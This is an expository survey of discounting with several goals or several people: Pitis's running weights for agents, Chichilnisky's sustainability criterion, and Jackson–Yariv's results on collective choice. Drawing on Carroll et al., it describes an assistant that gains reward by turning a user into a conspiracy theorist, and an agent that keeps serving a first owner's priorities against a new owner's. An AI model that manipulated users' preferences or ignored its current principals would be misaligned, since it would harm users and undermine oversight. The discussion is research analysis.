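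The patient total eventually determines the controller's choices because the weight of the impatient total falls faster. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the impatient total loses more than half of its relative weight each period. In *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student report supervised by Adam Shwartz, Carmon (2007) explains how to find a date after which the patient total is certain to determine the choices.

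Let β₁ be the largest discount factor and β₂, β₃ and so on the others. Let ε be the smallest amount that the agent can lose in the patient total by one wrong action, if it acts as well as possible for that total afterwards. For each other total k, let R_k be the largest gap, over all states, between the best and the worst value that the agent can get. At date n, a wrong action costs the patient total at least β₁ⁿ × ε. The other totals can gain at most β₂ⁿ × R₂ + β₃ⁿ × R₃ + …. Dividing both by β₁ⁿ shows that the wrong action can't be worthwhile once

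ε > (β₂/β₁)ⁿ × R₂ + (β₃/β₁)ⁿ × R₃ + …

Each ratio is below 1, so the right side shrinks to zero and the condition eventually holds. If several actions tie on the patient total, the next most patient total breaks the tie in the same way, and so on.

With factors of 0.9 and 0.4, ε is 0.04 and R₂ is 0.1. The right side is 0.1 at date 0, 0.044 at date 1 and 0.020 at date 2, so the patient total is certain to determine the choice from date 2. The best plan invests one period earlier, so the formula gives an upper bound on the date, not the exact date. The table shows what happens as the patient factor approaches 1.

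| Patient factor | Best number of harvests before investing | Date from the formula | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.320 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 1.469 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 6 | 1.496 |
| Average reward instead | No best number | None | Approaches 1.5 |

For every patient factor below 1, there is a best time to invest, but it gets later without limit as the factor approaches 1, because each extra period of delay reduces the patient total by less and less. An engineer who replaces the average with a factor of 0.999 therefore gets a best plan, but still has to decide how heavily to penalize a long delay.

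### Putting the clock in the state

A sum of several discounted totals becomes an ordinary discounted problem if the state includes the date. The new problem uses only the largest discount factor, β₁, so the designer multiplies each reward that had a smaller factor β_k by (β_k/β₁)ⁿ at date n. In the example, this means multiplying every reward by 0.05 + 0.3 × (4/9)ⁿ, which is 0.35 at date 0, 0.18 at date 1 and close to 0.05 later. Discounting at 0.9 then gives every plan the same value as before.

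Bellman's equation applies again, and a stationary policy for the new problem depends only on the state, which now includes the date. Adding the date gives the process infinitely many states, but the agent can use a single rule for every date after the one given by the formula, so it only has to work backwards from that date to find what to do earlier.

The agent's clock must keep running from the original date. An agent with factors of 0.9 and 0.4 that resets its clock every period will always plan to harvest once and then invest, so it harvests forever and scores 1.00. Unlike the agent with the average, it changes its mind. At the start it prefers investing at date 1 to investing at date 2, but at date 1 it prefers to wait until date 2.

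Adding a clock also works for other discount curves if their weights fall at least as fast as some exponential. Carmon points out that hyperbolic weights fall too slowly for this method. A clock also can't provide a best plan when the sum includes average reward, because the agent doesn't receive the average at any particular date.

The theorem about a final stationary rule is more limited. With infinitely many states or actions, the loss from a wrong action can be arbitrarily small, so ε can be zero and the formula may give no date. The discount curves also need a suitable form. Carmon gives an example with steep exponential discounting in which rewards also count double every sixth period. The agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 3, after which it waits two periods to choose again, and a reward of 4, after which it waits four. The best plan takes the 4 when rewards count double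 and the 3 at the next choice. This plan never settles on one action, so the agent always needs its clock, even though the weight of a reward always falls with delay.

Carmon also shows that the goal with the larger discount weights doesn't always determine the agent's choice in the long run. Suppose one goal's weights are the average of 0.75ⁿ and 0.25ⁿ, and another's are 0.25ⁿ. Under the first goal, staying put gives a reward of 6 per period, while moving gives 0 once and 8 per period afterwards. Staying and moving are equally good under 0.75ⁿ, so the 0.25ⁿ part makes staying better. But under the second goal, moving gives 100 per period afterwards, and this larger advantage shrinks no faster than the first goal's advantage from staying. The agent should therefore move at every date, even though the first goal's weights keep growing relative to the second's.

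### The same sum for generations

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed the same kind of sum for weighing the welfare of present and future generations. She wanted a complete ranking of utility streams that improves whenever any generation is better off. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, adds two axioms:

- No dictatorship of the present: the ranking must not depend only on what happens before some date, which can differ from one pair of streams to another.
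- No dictatorship of the future: the ranking must not ignore changes that affect only finitely many generations.

Discounted utility violates the first axiom. Suppose each generation's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If one stream's normalized discounted utility is 0.01 higher than another's, no change to either stream after the first 51 generations can reverse their order. Average utility violates the other axiom.

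Chichilnisky's solution is to add a term of each kind:

value = (weighted sum of all generations' utilities) + (a term for the long-run limit)

The weights in the sum are positive and have a finite total, as with exponential discounting. The other term depends on the level utility approaches in the very long run. She compares the ranking to adding the long-run average to a discounted sum. She also proves that every continuous ranking that satisfies her conditions has this general form if the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's doesn't depend on their utility levels. Her ranking doesn't conflict with Diamond's theorem because it gives generations unequal weights.

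The limit is easy to calculate for a stream that approaches a fixed value. For other streams, such as one that alternates between ever longer runs of good and bad generations, Chichilnisky uses a theorem that shows a suitable extension of the limit exists but gives no formula for it. A planner can therefore know that a complete ranking exists without being able to say how it ranks two such streams.

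Her main example is an economy that depends on trees. If it cuts too many during an early period, the trees eventually die out and utility falls to zero forever. For any discount factor, she can choose the length of the early period and the delay before extinction so that a planner who discounts by that factor loses the forest, while one who gives enough weight to the long run keeps it.

The long-run term would also protect the forest that Lauwers describes. Cutting sustainably gives 0.25 forever, so it scores 0.25 on both parts. Plans that destroy the forest score at most about 0.30 on the normalized discounted part and 0 on the limit. With equal weights, their combined score is at most about 0.15, however close γ is to 1. The planner keeps the forest as long as the discounted part has less than about 83% of the weight.

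The long-run term makes no difference if no positive level of consumption can last. Chichilnisky reports Geoffrey Heal's result for a resource that people can only use up, like a cake. Consumption must eventually approach zero, so the best plan is the same as with discounting alone. If people also value the remaining stock, the best plan leaves some of it unused, and the amount depends on the weight given to the long-run term.

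### When every generation waits for the next

A common objection to Chichilnisky's criterion is that it often yields no best plan. In the harvest example, any finite delay before investing leaves the limit at 2, so if each period is a generation, each generation can harvest and leave the investment to the next. If they all do this, no one invests, and utility stays at 1 forever. The tree economy avoids this problem because the trees die out unless the early generations act.

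Letting the discounting vary over time can make a solution possible. Chichilnisky credits this suggestion to Robert Solow and says that under certain conditions it is necessary for a solution to exist. In the harvest example, a solution would exist if the discount factor between adjacent periods rose from 0.4 to above 0.5 at some date and stayed there, because from then on the discounted part would also favor investing at once.

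This works only if the changes are tied to calendar dates. If each generation restarts the schedule, the factor between the present and the next period is always 0.4, so the date at which waiting stops being worthwhile never arrives.

### A rule that depends on who is better off

*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2012) avoids a separate long-run term. It keeps the recursive form in Koopmans's proof and adds a condition called Hammond Equity for the Future. Under this condition, a sacrifice by the present generation can't make the stream worse if it raises every later generation to the same higher level and the present generation is still better off than they are.

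The resulting rules take the present generation's well-being into account only if the future is better off. In a simple example, u is the present generation's utility and V is the value of the rest of the stream. If V is higher than u, the value of the whole stream is (1−γ)u + γV, as with normalized discounting. Otherwise it is V.

Under this rule, cutting the forest sustainably is worth 0.25. Any plan that destroys it is worth 0, because the generations that cut at full capacity are better off than later ones, so their gains don't count. The planner therefore keeps the forest whatever the value of γ. Asheim and colleagues prove that all rules of this kind satisfy Chichilnisky's two axioms.

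In the harvest example with γ = 0.4, investing is worth 0.8, now or later, and harvesting forever is worth 1. So a best plan exists, and it is to harvest forever. The generation that invests would be worse off than all those after it, so its loss counts, and with γ = 0.4 the later gains are too small to make up for it. With γ above 0.5, the planner invests at once. Asheim and colleagues prove that such rules exist in general, but this does not guarantee that every planning problem has a best plan.

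Because the rule is recursive, later generations can apply it again without tracking how much time has passed, and they will keep to the same plan. But the rule gives no weight to some gains that leave no generation worse off. For example, it ranks a utility of 0.25 forever equally with a utility of 1 for a hundred generations followed by 0.25 forever.

The rule also doesn't fix the trade-off between generations. A gain to the present has a weight of 1−γ if the future is better off and no weight if it isn't. This conflicts with Koopmans's condition that the trade-off between the first two periods must not depend on what happens later. Asheim and colleagues think this condition is particularly questionable ethically. They argue that whether a generation should sacrifice for the next can depend on how well off later generations will be.

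## An agent serving two goals with different discount factors

An agent that maximizes the sum of two discounted totals with different discount factors needs to know the date, as Feinberg and Shwartz proved. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that a rational agent generally can't avoid this by combining the goals in some other way. Even if each goal has a reward that depends only on the current state and action, the combined goal generally can't have such a reward and a discount factor of its own unless the original goals share a discount factor. The paper covers artificial agents that serve several objectives or several people at once.

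### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the problem with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Every day, an agent either plays or works. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 to one goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3 to the other goal, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gives the goals equal weight, so it adds their discounted totals.

| Plan | Play total | Work total | Sum |
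|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. Seen from the first day, play on that day is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3. On the second day, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and work's advantage is larger on the third.

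An agent that replans each day with equal weights repeats the first day's comparison every morning. It always plans to start work tomorrow, so it plays forever and gets 1.00, the worst result in the table. The harvesting agent with factors of 0.9 and 0.4 failed the same way when it reset its clock.

Foresight alone doesn't help either. Today's choice has no effect on what the agent can do tomorrow, so even if the agent correctly predicts that it will always play, it still prefers 0.5 to 0.3 today. It needs some way to commit to future choices, or a reason to weigh the goals differently tomorrow.

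### Four conditions on the agent

Pitis asks whether any combined ranking of plans could satisfy four conditions:

- Expected utility: each goal ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and so does the agent that combines the goals.
- Dynamic consistency: taking an action doesn't change how the agent ranks the plans that can follow it.
- Pareto indifference: if every goal is indifferent between two prospects, the agent is too.
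- Technical conditions, which exclude badly behaved or trivial cases.

As in the 2019 paper on discount factors that vary with the situation, the ranking may depend on the current state but not on the date or the past.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an agent that maximizes expected utility and satisfies Pareto indifference must combine its goals as a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose one plan gives two goals utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. A coin toss between the plans gives each goal an expected utility of 5. By Pareto indifference, the agent must value the toss the same as a plan that gives each goal 5 for certain. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, the toss is also worth the midpoint between its values for the two original plans. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of plans and every other set of odds, and only a weighted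 sum (plus a constant) meets both conditions in every case. The weights are the same for all plans. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so a designer who wants to exclude them must also require the agent to prefer any plan that gives every goal higher expected utility.

### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Harsanyi's theorem fixes how the agent combines the goals, and dynamic consistency fixes how it discounts. Let U₁ and U₂ be the utilities of the two goals from tomorrow on, and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Today, each goal discounts its own future by its own factor. The weighted sum therefore gives the future a value of

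w₁γ₁U₁ + w₂γ₂U₂

But the agent also has a value equation of its own, in which a single factor γ multiplies the whole of its future utility:

γ × (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂)

These two expressions can differ only by a constant, whatever the agent plans to do tomorrow. Suppose the agent can choose between later plans that differ in U₁ but not in U₂. A change in U₁ must then change both expressions by the same amount, so γ₁ equals γ. If the agent can also vary U₂ alone, γ₂ equals γ as well. So every goal with a nonzero weight must have the same discount factor as the agent.

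For example, suppose one later plan is worth 10 for play and nothing for work, and another is worth 10 for work and nothing for play. An agent that weights the two goals equally will be indifferent between the plans tomorrow. Today, though, it discounts the first to 5 and the second to 9, so it strictly prefers the second. If someone adds a small bonus to the first plan, the agent will choose the second today and want to switch tomorrow.

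Letting the agent's discount factor vary, as in the 2019 paper, doesn't solve the problem. The same factor still multiplies the future value of both goals, so it can't halve the value of future play while reducing the value of future work by only a tenth.

Combining goals can require more than a Markovian reward even when they all share one discount factor. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, in this case, such a reward can express a combined objective only if the objective is a weighted sum of the individual rewards. For instance, a single Markovian reward can't express the objective of maximizing the result of whichever goal does worst. Pitis shows that a Markovian reward can't express even a weighted sum once the discount factors differ.

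### A running weight for each goal

Pitis's way out is to let the weights depend on the past. The proof also shows how they must change. The two expressions for the value of the future agree if

γ × (goal's weight tomorrow) = (goal's discount factor) × (goal's weight today)

Each period, the agent multiplies every goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. It then divides all the weights by γ, which leaves their ratios unchanged and so doesn't affect its choices. The agent has to store one extra number per goal.

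In the example, the agent plays whenever 0.5 times the weight of play exceeds 0.3 times the weight of work, which means whenever play has more than 60% of the weight of work. On the first day the weights are equal, so it plays. By the second day, play's weight has fallen to 0.5 and work's to 0.9, a ratio of 56%, so it works. The ratio is 31% on the third day and keeps falling, so the agent works from then on and gets the full 3.20. It can replan every morning and still keep the same plan.

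The combined reward is non-Markovian, because a day of play counts for less the later it comes. Adding the weights to the state makes it Markovian, as adding the date did for Feinberg and Shwartz's sums. If each goal's discount factor is constant, the date is enough, because the agent can calculate the weights from it. But if a goal's factor varies with the state, as it did for the robot on the stairs, the goal's weight also depends on which states the agent has visited.

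In Pitis, the conditions determine only how the weights change relative to each other, so the designer can choose the agent's overall discount factor γ freely and adjust the weights to match. The table shows three choices that lead to the same behavior.

| Overall factor γ | Play's weight on days 1, 2 and 3 | Work's weight on days 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.8, 3.24 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.56, 0.31 | 1, 1, 1 |
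| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |

The factor doesn't have to be constant either. If the designer keeps the weights adding up to 1, γ is 0.70 on the first day and 0.76 on the second, and then approaches 0.9. An observer could describe this agent as growing more patient over time, although each goal's discount factor stays fixed. So it makes little sense to ask how patient the combined agent really is. But some choices of γ may work better than others for a learning program. With γ = 0.5, for instance, the weight of work grows without limit, and so do the rewards the program has to learn from.

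### A test on video games

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, update weights in this way for a single reward stream. They approximate their agent's hyperbolic discount curve by a weighted sum of exponential curves. The agent learns a separate value for each exponential factor and combines these values with weights that change over time. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues kept the weights fixed. Moghimi and colleagues call this incoherent because the agent starts again with a new objective at each step, as the procrastinator does each morning.

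Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari games. Updating the weights gave better results in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18% and an average of 40%. Some of this improvement might come from telling the agent the time, but their method also did considerably better than an agent that knew the time and still reset its weights.

Each method ran only three times per game, for a fifth of the usual training time, so results for individual games are uncertain. The improvement may also have another cause. Updating the weights makes the agent rely more and more on its most patient discount factor as a game goes on, which should help if late points count as much as early ones. The agents had a single goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would accept the method for combining several goals.

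### The first period rules forever

Under Pitis's scheme, the agent always acts on the weights it had in the first period, adjusted for the time that has passed. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of the weight of work. A day of play would have to give a reward of more than 107, instead of 0.5, for the agent to take a day off.

In the work-and-play example, this loses little value as judged on later days. An agent that weighed the goals equally again on day 11 would value working forever at 3.00, which is 0.20 less than playing once first but three times the 1.00 it would get by replanning every day. The loss is larger if priorities change. Suppose a new owner takes over the agent on day 11 and gives play ten times the weight of work. To the new owner, working forever is worth 3 and playing forever is worth 10, yet the agent keeps working because of what the first owner wanted.

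*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties for an agent that keeps learning throughout one uninterrupted life. One is that the agent should change how it trades off delays, competing objectives and risks when conditions and priorities change. An agent that follows the first period's weights forever lacks this property.

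*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for an assistant serving one person whose preferences change. If the assistant keeps maximizing what the person wanted at the start, it can cause "reward lock-in". In the paper's example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to normal. If Bob believes in conspiracies at the start, the assistant keeps showing them to him forever, although he would reject them if it stopped.

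Letting Bob's current preferences decide can reward the assistant for changing them. If he starts out normal, the first conspiracy theory he is shown lowers his satisfaction by 100. He then becomes a believer, and each later one raises it by 100. Over more than two periods, an assistant that adds up his satisfaction at each moment therefore does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards undesirable influence or makes the assistant so cautious that it often does nothing.

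Bob's case differs from work and play because the assistant can change what he wants. When an agent can't change later preferences, taking them into account at least gives it no reason to manipulate them. A designer who wants later preferences to count should therefore check whether the agent can influence them.

### Starting again, or letting the past fade

Pitis suggests two compromises between the first period and later ones. One is N-step commitment, in which the agent follows its plan for N periods, then resets its weights and makes a new plan. In the work-and-play example, the agent plays on the first day of each N-day stretch and works on the rest. The table shows the value of this schedule, judged from the first day.

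| Days between resets | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| Never resets | 3.20 |

An agent that resets every ten days loses only 5% of the best possible value, and whoever is in charge can revise the weights every ten days. But the agent is no longer dynamically consistent, because on the first day it plans to work on day 11 but plays when that day comes.

Historical discounting is more gradual. The preferences of earlier periods keep counting, but their influence fades at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 it doesn't fade at all, so the agent keeps following the first period's preferences. In Pitis's table of results for the example, the value is 2.635 at η = 0 and 3.200 at η = 1. Even the lower figure is far above the 1.00 that the agent gets by replanning every day with equal weights.

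The four conditions don't determine which N or η to use. A designer has to decide how long the past should constrain the agent's present choices, which is also a question about time preference, but applied to the past.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives a practical reason to let the past fade, although it doesn't apply Pitis's method. It studies programs that divide goods fairly among several people, which requires remembering what each person has received. If each person can receive up to 1 unit per period, a full running total can reach 1,000 after 1,000 periods and keep growing. If the program instead multiplies the old total by 0.9 before adding each new amount, the total never exceeds 10, so the program faces a limited range of situations however long it runs. Kumar and Yeoh report that their program learned fair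 policies with the fading memory but failed with the full one as the time horizon grew.

They also think a perfect memory can be unfair. Suppose Alice is alone for ten periods and does well, and then Bob arrives. A program that equalizes their running totals gives everything to Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. With a fading memory, Bob gets some priority, but for a shorter time.

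Pitis's weights avoid the size problem because the designer can keep them between 0 and 1, but the impatient goal's share still shrinks towards zero. After 100 days, play has less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the weight of work. A designer would let the past fade here to give play weight again, rather than to save memory.

### Which condition would a critic drop?

Dynamic consistency is hard to give up completely, because an agent without it can end up like the procrastinator. A critic is more likely to object to expected utility. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions its assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Work and play might likewise have no common measure. The paper also objects to the independence axiom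 because it excludes some attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by independence their preference should not change.

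Without expected utility, neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Pitis's proof applies. But dropping it hardly helps the procrastinator, whose choices involve no chance. An agent that adds the two totals with equal weights each morning plays forever, whatever its preferences over lotteries. An agent that can't compare work and play avoids the contradiction but still has to decide what to do today.

Another objection to Pareto indifference is that it leaves no room for fairness. Suppose two friends with opposite tastes will have ten dinners together, and each cares only about how many are at the kind of restaurant they like. An assistant can alternate between the two kinds, or toss a coin once and follow the winner's taste for all ten. Each friend expects five good dinners either way, so both are indifferent, and Pareto indifference requires the assistant to be indifferent too. But most people would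 say it should alternate.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) mentions Pitis's result and proposes scoring a sequence of decisions by how well it serves different people at different times. In the paper's restaurant example, an assistant books dinners for five friends. After every ten restaurants, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind, and the score is the product of all these counts. With the two friends, alternating scores 5 × 5 = 25 and either result of the coin toss scores 10 × 0 = 0. The score also measures fairness along the way, so the assistant can't make one friend wait years for a turn. But Klassen and colleagues note that the assistant would generally have to remember part of the past. An agent that gives up Pareto indifference therefore still needs a memory, though what it needs to remember changes.

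Another way to avoid the conflict is to require all goals to have the same discount factor. Many definitions do this. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), for example, gives an agent a separate reward for each objective but a single discount factor for all of them. Other definitions let the factors differ. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about language models that use tools, gives each objective its own. If a designer adds those discounted totals with fixed weights, the agent needs to know how far into the task it is. Keeping track of this is easier than in an endless task, because each task has a definite first step from which to count.

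Whether it is reasonable to require a common discount factor depends on why the goals' future rewards are discounted. If the factor is the chance that the agent survives the period, it should be the same for work and play, because a breakdown ends both. Pitis compares this with probabilities, which must already be the same for all the goals for Harsanyi's theorem to apply. If the factors express how impatient different people are, there may be no fact that settles their disagreement. A designer can give a common factor to goals she writes herself, but people already have their own discount factors. Jackson and Yariv prove a related impossibility result for groups whose members differ in patience.

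## Committees and governments that pool different discount rates

A couple with joint savings, a village with one fishing ground and a country with a climate policy must each make one plan for members who are not equally patient. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5% of the total variation in patience. Spouses differ in patience partly because their life expectancies differ. Martin Browning estimated from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years of life than he can.

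Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider a group whose members all discount exponentially, each with their own discount factor, and all receive the same stream of consumption. They prove that any method of combining the members' utilities into one is time inconsistent if it meets two conditions:

- Unanimity, or Pareto efficiency: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
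- No dictator: the group's ranking does not simply copy that of one member, or of several members who all have the same preferences.

They call a group time-consistent if it ranks streams as Koopmans's consumer does and uses the same ranking at every date. This requirement is stronger than keeping to a plan, and critics of the theorem have focused on it.

### Why the group can't use an average factor

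By Koopmans's theorem, such a group needs a constant discount factor. The proof in an earlier working paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), shows that any factor that isn't some member's own will sometimes make the group reject what everyone wants. Averaging the members' factors, a seemingly natural choice, doesn't work for this reason.

Suppose a committee has two members, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the committee uses a discount factor of 0.7. Utility equals consumption. A proposal would add 47 units of consumption now, take away 140 next period and add 100 the period after.

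| Discount factor | Now | Next period | Period after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (impatient member) | +47 | −70 | +25 | +2 |
| 0.7 (committee) | +47 | −98 | +49 | −2 |
| 0.9 (patient member) | +47 | −126 | +81 | +2 |

Both members accept the loss in the middle, the impatient one for the early gain and the patient one for the late gain, but the committee turns the proposal down. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a proposal for any factor between the members' own. A factor outside that range fails for a simpler reason. At 0.95, for example, the committee would choose 10.8 next period over 10 now, although both members prefer 10 now.

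So the committee has to use one member's discount factor. A similar argument shows that it must also use that member's utility function, which makes the member a dictator. Pakhnin points out that "dictator" has an unusual meaning here. A rule that always follows the member with the median discount factor counts as dictatorial, although nobody appoints that member in advance and another group would have a different median member.

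The conflict can arise only when there are at least three periods and members differ in patience. With only two periods, or when each stream contains a single payment, the group can use the average discount factor without overruling everyone. Members who want different things but share a discount factor can average their utilities and discount the result by that factor.

Unlike Pitis's proof for an agent with several goals, this one doesn't rely on expected utility, because Jackson and Yariv's streams involve no chance.

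### How equal weights produce present bias

If the committee gives its two members equal weight, a reward t periods away has a weight of (0.5^t + 0.9^t)/2.

| Periods from now | Weight of a reward | Patient member's share of that weight | Factor for one more period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 64% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 76% | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 95% | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 99.7% | 0.899 |

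The committee takes 10 now over 14 next period because it values the 14 at only 9.8 today. If both payments are ten periods further off, it prefers the 14, which it values the same as 12.6 paid on the date the 10 would arrive. Delaying both payments by one period is enough to reverse the choice. The impatient member cares so little about distant rewards that the patient member decides how the group trades one against another, though the patient member has much less influence over choices about the present.

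Jackson and Yariv prove that the same thing happens with any positive weights and any set of unequal discount factors, as long as the members share a utility function. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the hyperbolic curve that economists have used for individuals. A group in which 30% of members care only about the present and 70% have a factor of 0.95 has quasi-hyperbolic weights, with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95, the values that Laibson and colleagues estimated.

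This also affects the evidence on individuals, because a researcher who fits one discount curve to the average choices of many people may find present bias even if each person's choices are consistent over time.

A group can't avoid present bias by choosing its own weights for each delay. Jackson and Yariv show that, under a technical condition on the shared utility function, a group that respects its members' unanimous preferences must use an average of their weights. It then either has present bias or follows one member's preferences.

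### Voting instead of adding up

A committee could also vote on streams, without adding up anyone's utility. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members, whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. With convenient numbers, it looks like this:

| Stream | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
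| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C, so no option beats both of the others. The member with the middle level of patience prefers A, but the most patient and least patient members both vote for B over A. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist in any group of three or more if no majority shares a discount factor and the members can vote on any stream.

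Pakhnin describes a procedure by Borissov and colleagues that avoids the cycles. Each period, the members vote only on what share of the remaining stock to use in that period, and they correctly forecast later votes. Suppose a stock has to last three periods, the median discount factor is 0.5, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them. The group uses 57% of the stock in the first period, two thirds of what remains in the second, and the rest in the third.

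The group keeps to this plan because it is the median member's own best plan. The other members' patience affects the outcome only by determining who the median member is. It also matters that members vote on shares. If they voted on amounts and took later amounts as given, the size of the stock would leave them nothing to decide.

### Sixty social planners

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had volunteers act as social planners to find out how people pool the preferences of others. Sixty people at a laboratory in Los Angeles made 38 choices each, and every choice affected only other participants. The experimenters worried that real delays would bring in the volunteers' own impatience and access to credit, so they used tokens of different colors to represent periods instead of making anyone wait for money. A participant assigned a discount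 factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

In the main sessions, the planners saw only the resulting payoffs. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third received 80 regardless.

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
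| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the planners chose the 105 in the first two rows and the 160 in the last two. Across several such pairs, three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or showed no clear pattern.

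Jackson and Yariv also estimated each planner's objective, using a formula in which a higher total payoff raises the score and inequality lowers it. About a third of the planners acted as pure utilitarians, who care only about the total. The rest also disliked inequality, most of them only slightly. The formula fits about 72% of the choices if all planners give inequality the same weight, and 82% if the weight can vary by planner.

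The experiment is good evidence that people who pool unequal discount factors don't behave like a single exponential discounter, but weaker evidence that they abandon plans. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the planners chose between fixed streams and never got to choose again later, so the study tests only stationarity. A utilitarian who picks the 105 in the first pair and the 160 in the second has picked the larger total both times.

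Groups that discuss a decision may behave differently from a planner who decides for them. Pakhnin cites an experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues in which 60 people voted in groups of five. The groups made the patient choice 80.6% of the time, compared with 42.3% for individuals, and mostly discounted at a constant rate. Simple averaging does not easily explain these results. Pakhnin suggests that people become more patient when they think about a shared good, and the members could also influence one another.

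### Changing the weights with the date

Millner and Heal's main objection is that Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes time invariance. A non-dictatorial group whose members have different discount factors can't have a stationary ranking. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, so the group can be time-invariant or time-consistent, but not both. Assuming invariance therefore makes the group inconsistent. If the group's rule may depend on the calendar date, the group can stick to its plans without a dictator.

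Each member's weight must be multiplied every period by that member's discount factor, as Pitis found for an agent with two goals. In the committee of two, equal weights become 36% and 64% of the total after one period. Today the committee prefers 14 in period 2 to 10 in period 1. When period 1 arrives, the new weights give it a one-period discount factor of 0.757, so the 14 is worth 10.6 and the committee keeps waiting. If the weights were reset to equal, the 14 would be worth 9.8 and the committee would take the 10.

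Millner and Heal defend the fairness of the impatient member's loss of influence with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at the age of 60. A planner divides it equally. Ada spends most of her half within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who applies the same rule at every date then looks only at what is left and divides it equally again, so Bertha has to pay for Ada's spending. Most people would find that wrong.

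The shrinking weights can also be read as fixed weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance, including what she has already enjoyed, because both lead to the same choices. On this reading, Ada keeps the same influence throughout but takes her share early.

Some evidence suggests that families work like this. Adams and colleagues studied what households bought and rejected the hypothesis that a household acts like a single exponential discounter. They found considerable support for a model in which the members' weights change over time. They took this as a sign that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal point out that a consistent household would use exactly these changing weights.

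### Members who consume separately

The twins have separate bank accounts, whereas Jackson and Yariv's members share everything. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) studies a group whose members invest together but consume separately. Suppose the members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 divide 100 units every period, start with equal weights, and each value an extra unit half as much when they consume twice as much. An efficient plan gives them 50 each in the first period, 36 and 64 in the second, and about 0.3 and 99.7 after ten periods.

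Both members can agree to this at the start, because each gets more in the periods they care about more. The group's discount factor is the weighted average of theirs, and it rises from 0.70 towards 0.90 as the weights change, but the group has no reason to revise its plan. Alcalá shows that the changing weights can result from an efficient agreement between the members, without a planner imposing them.

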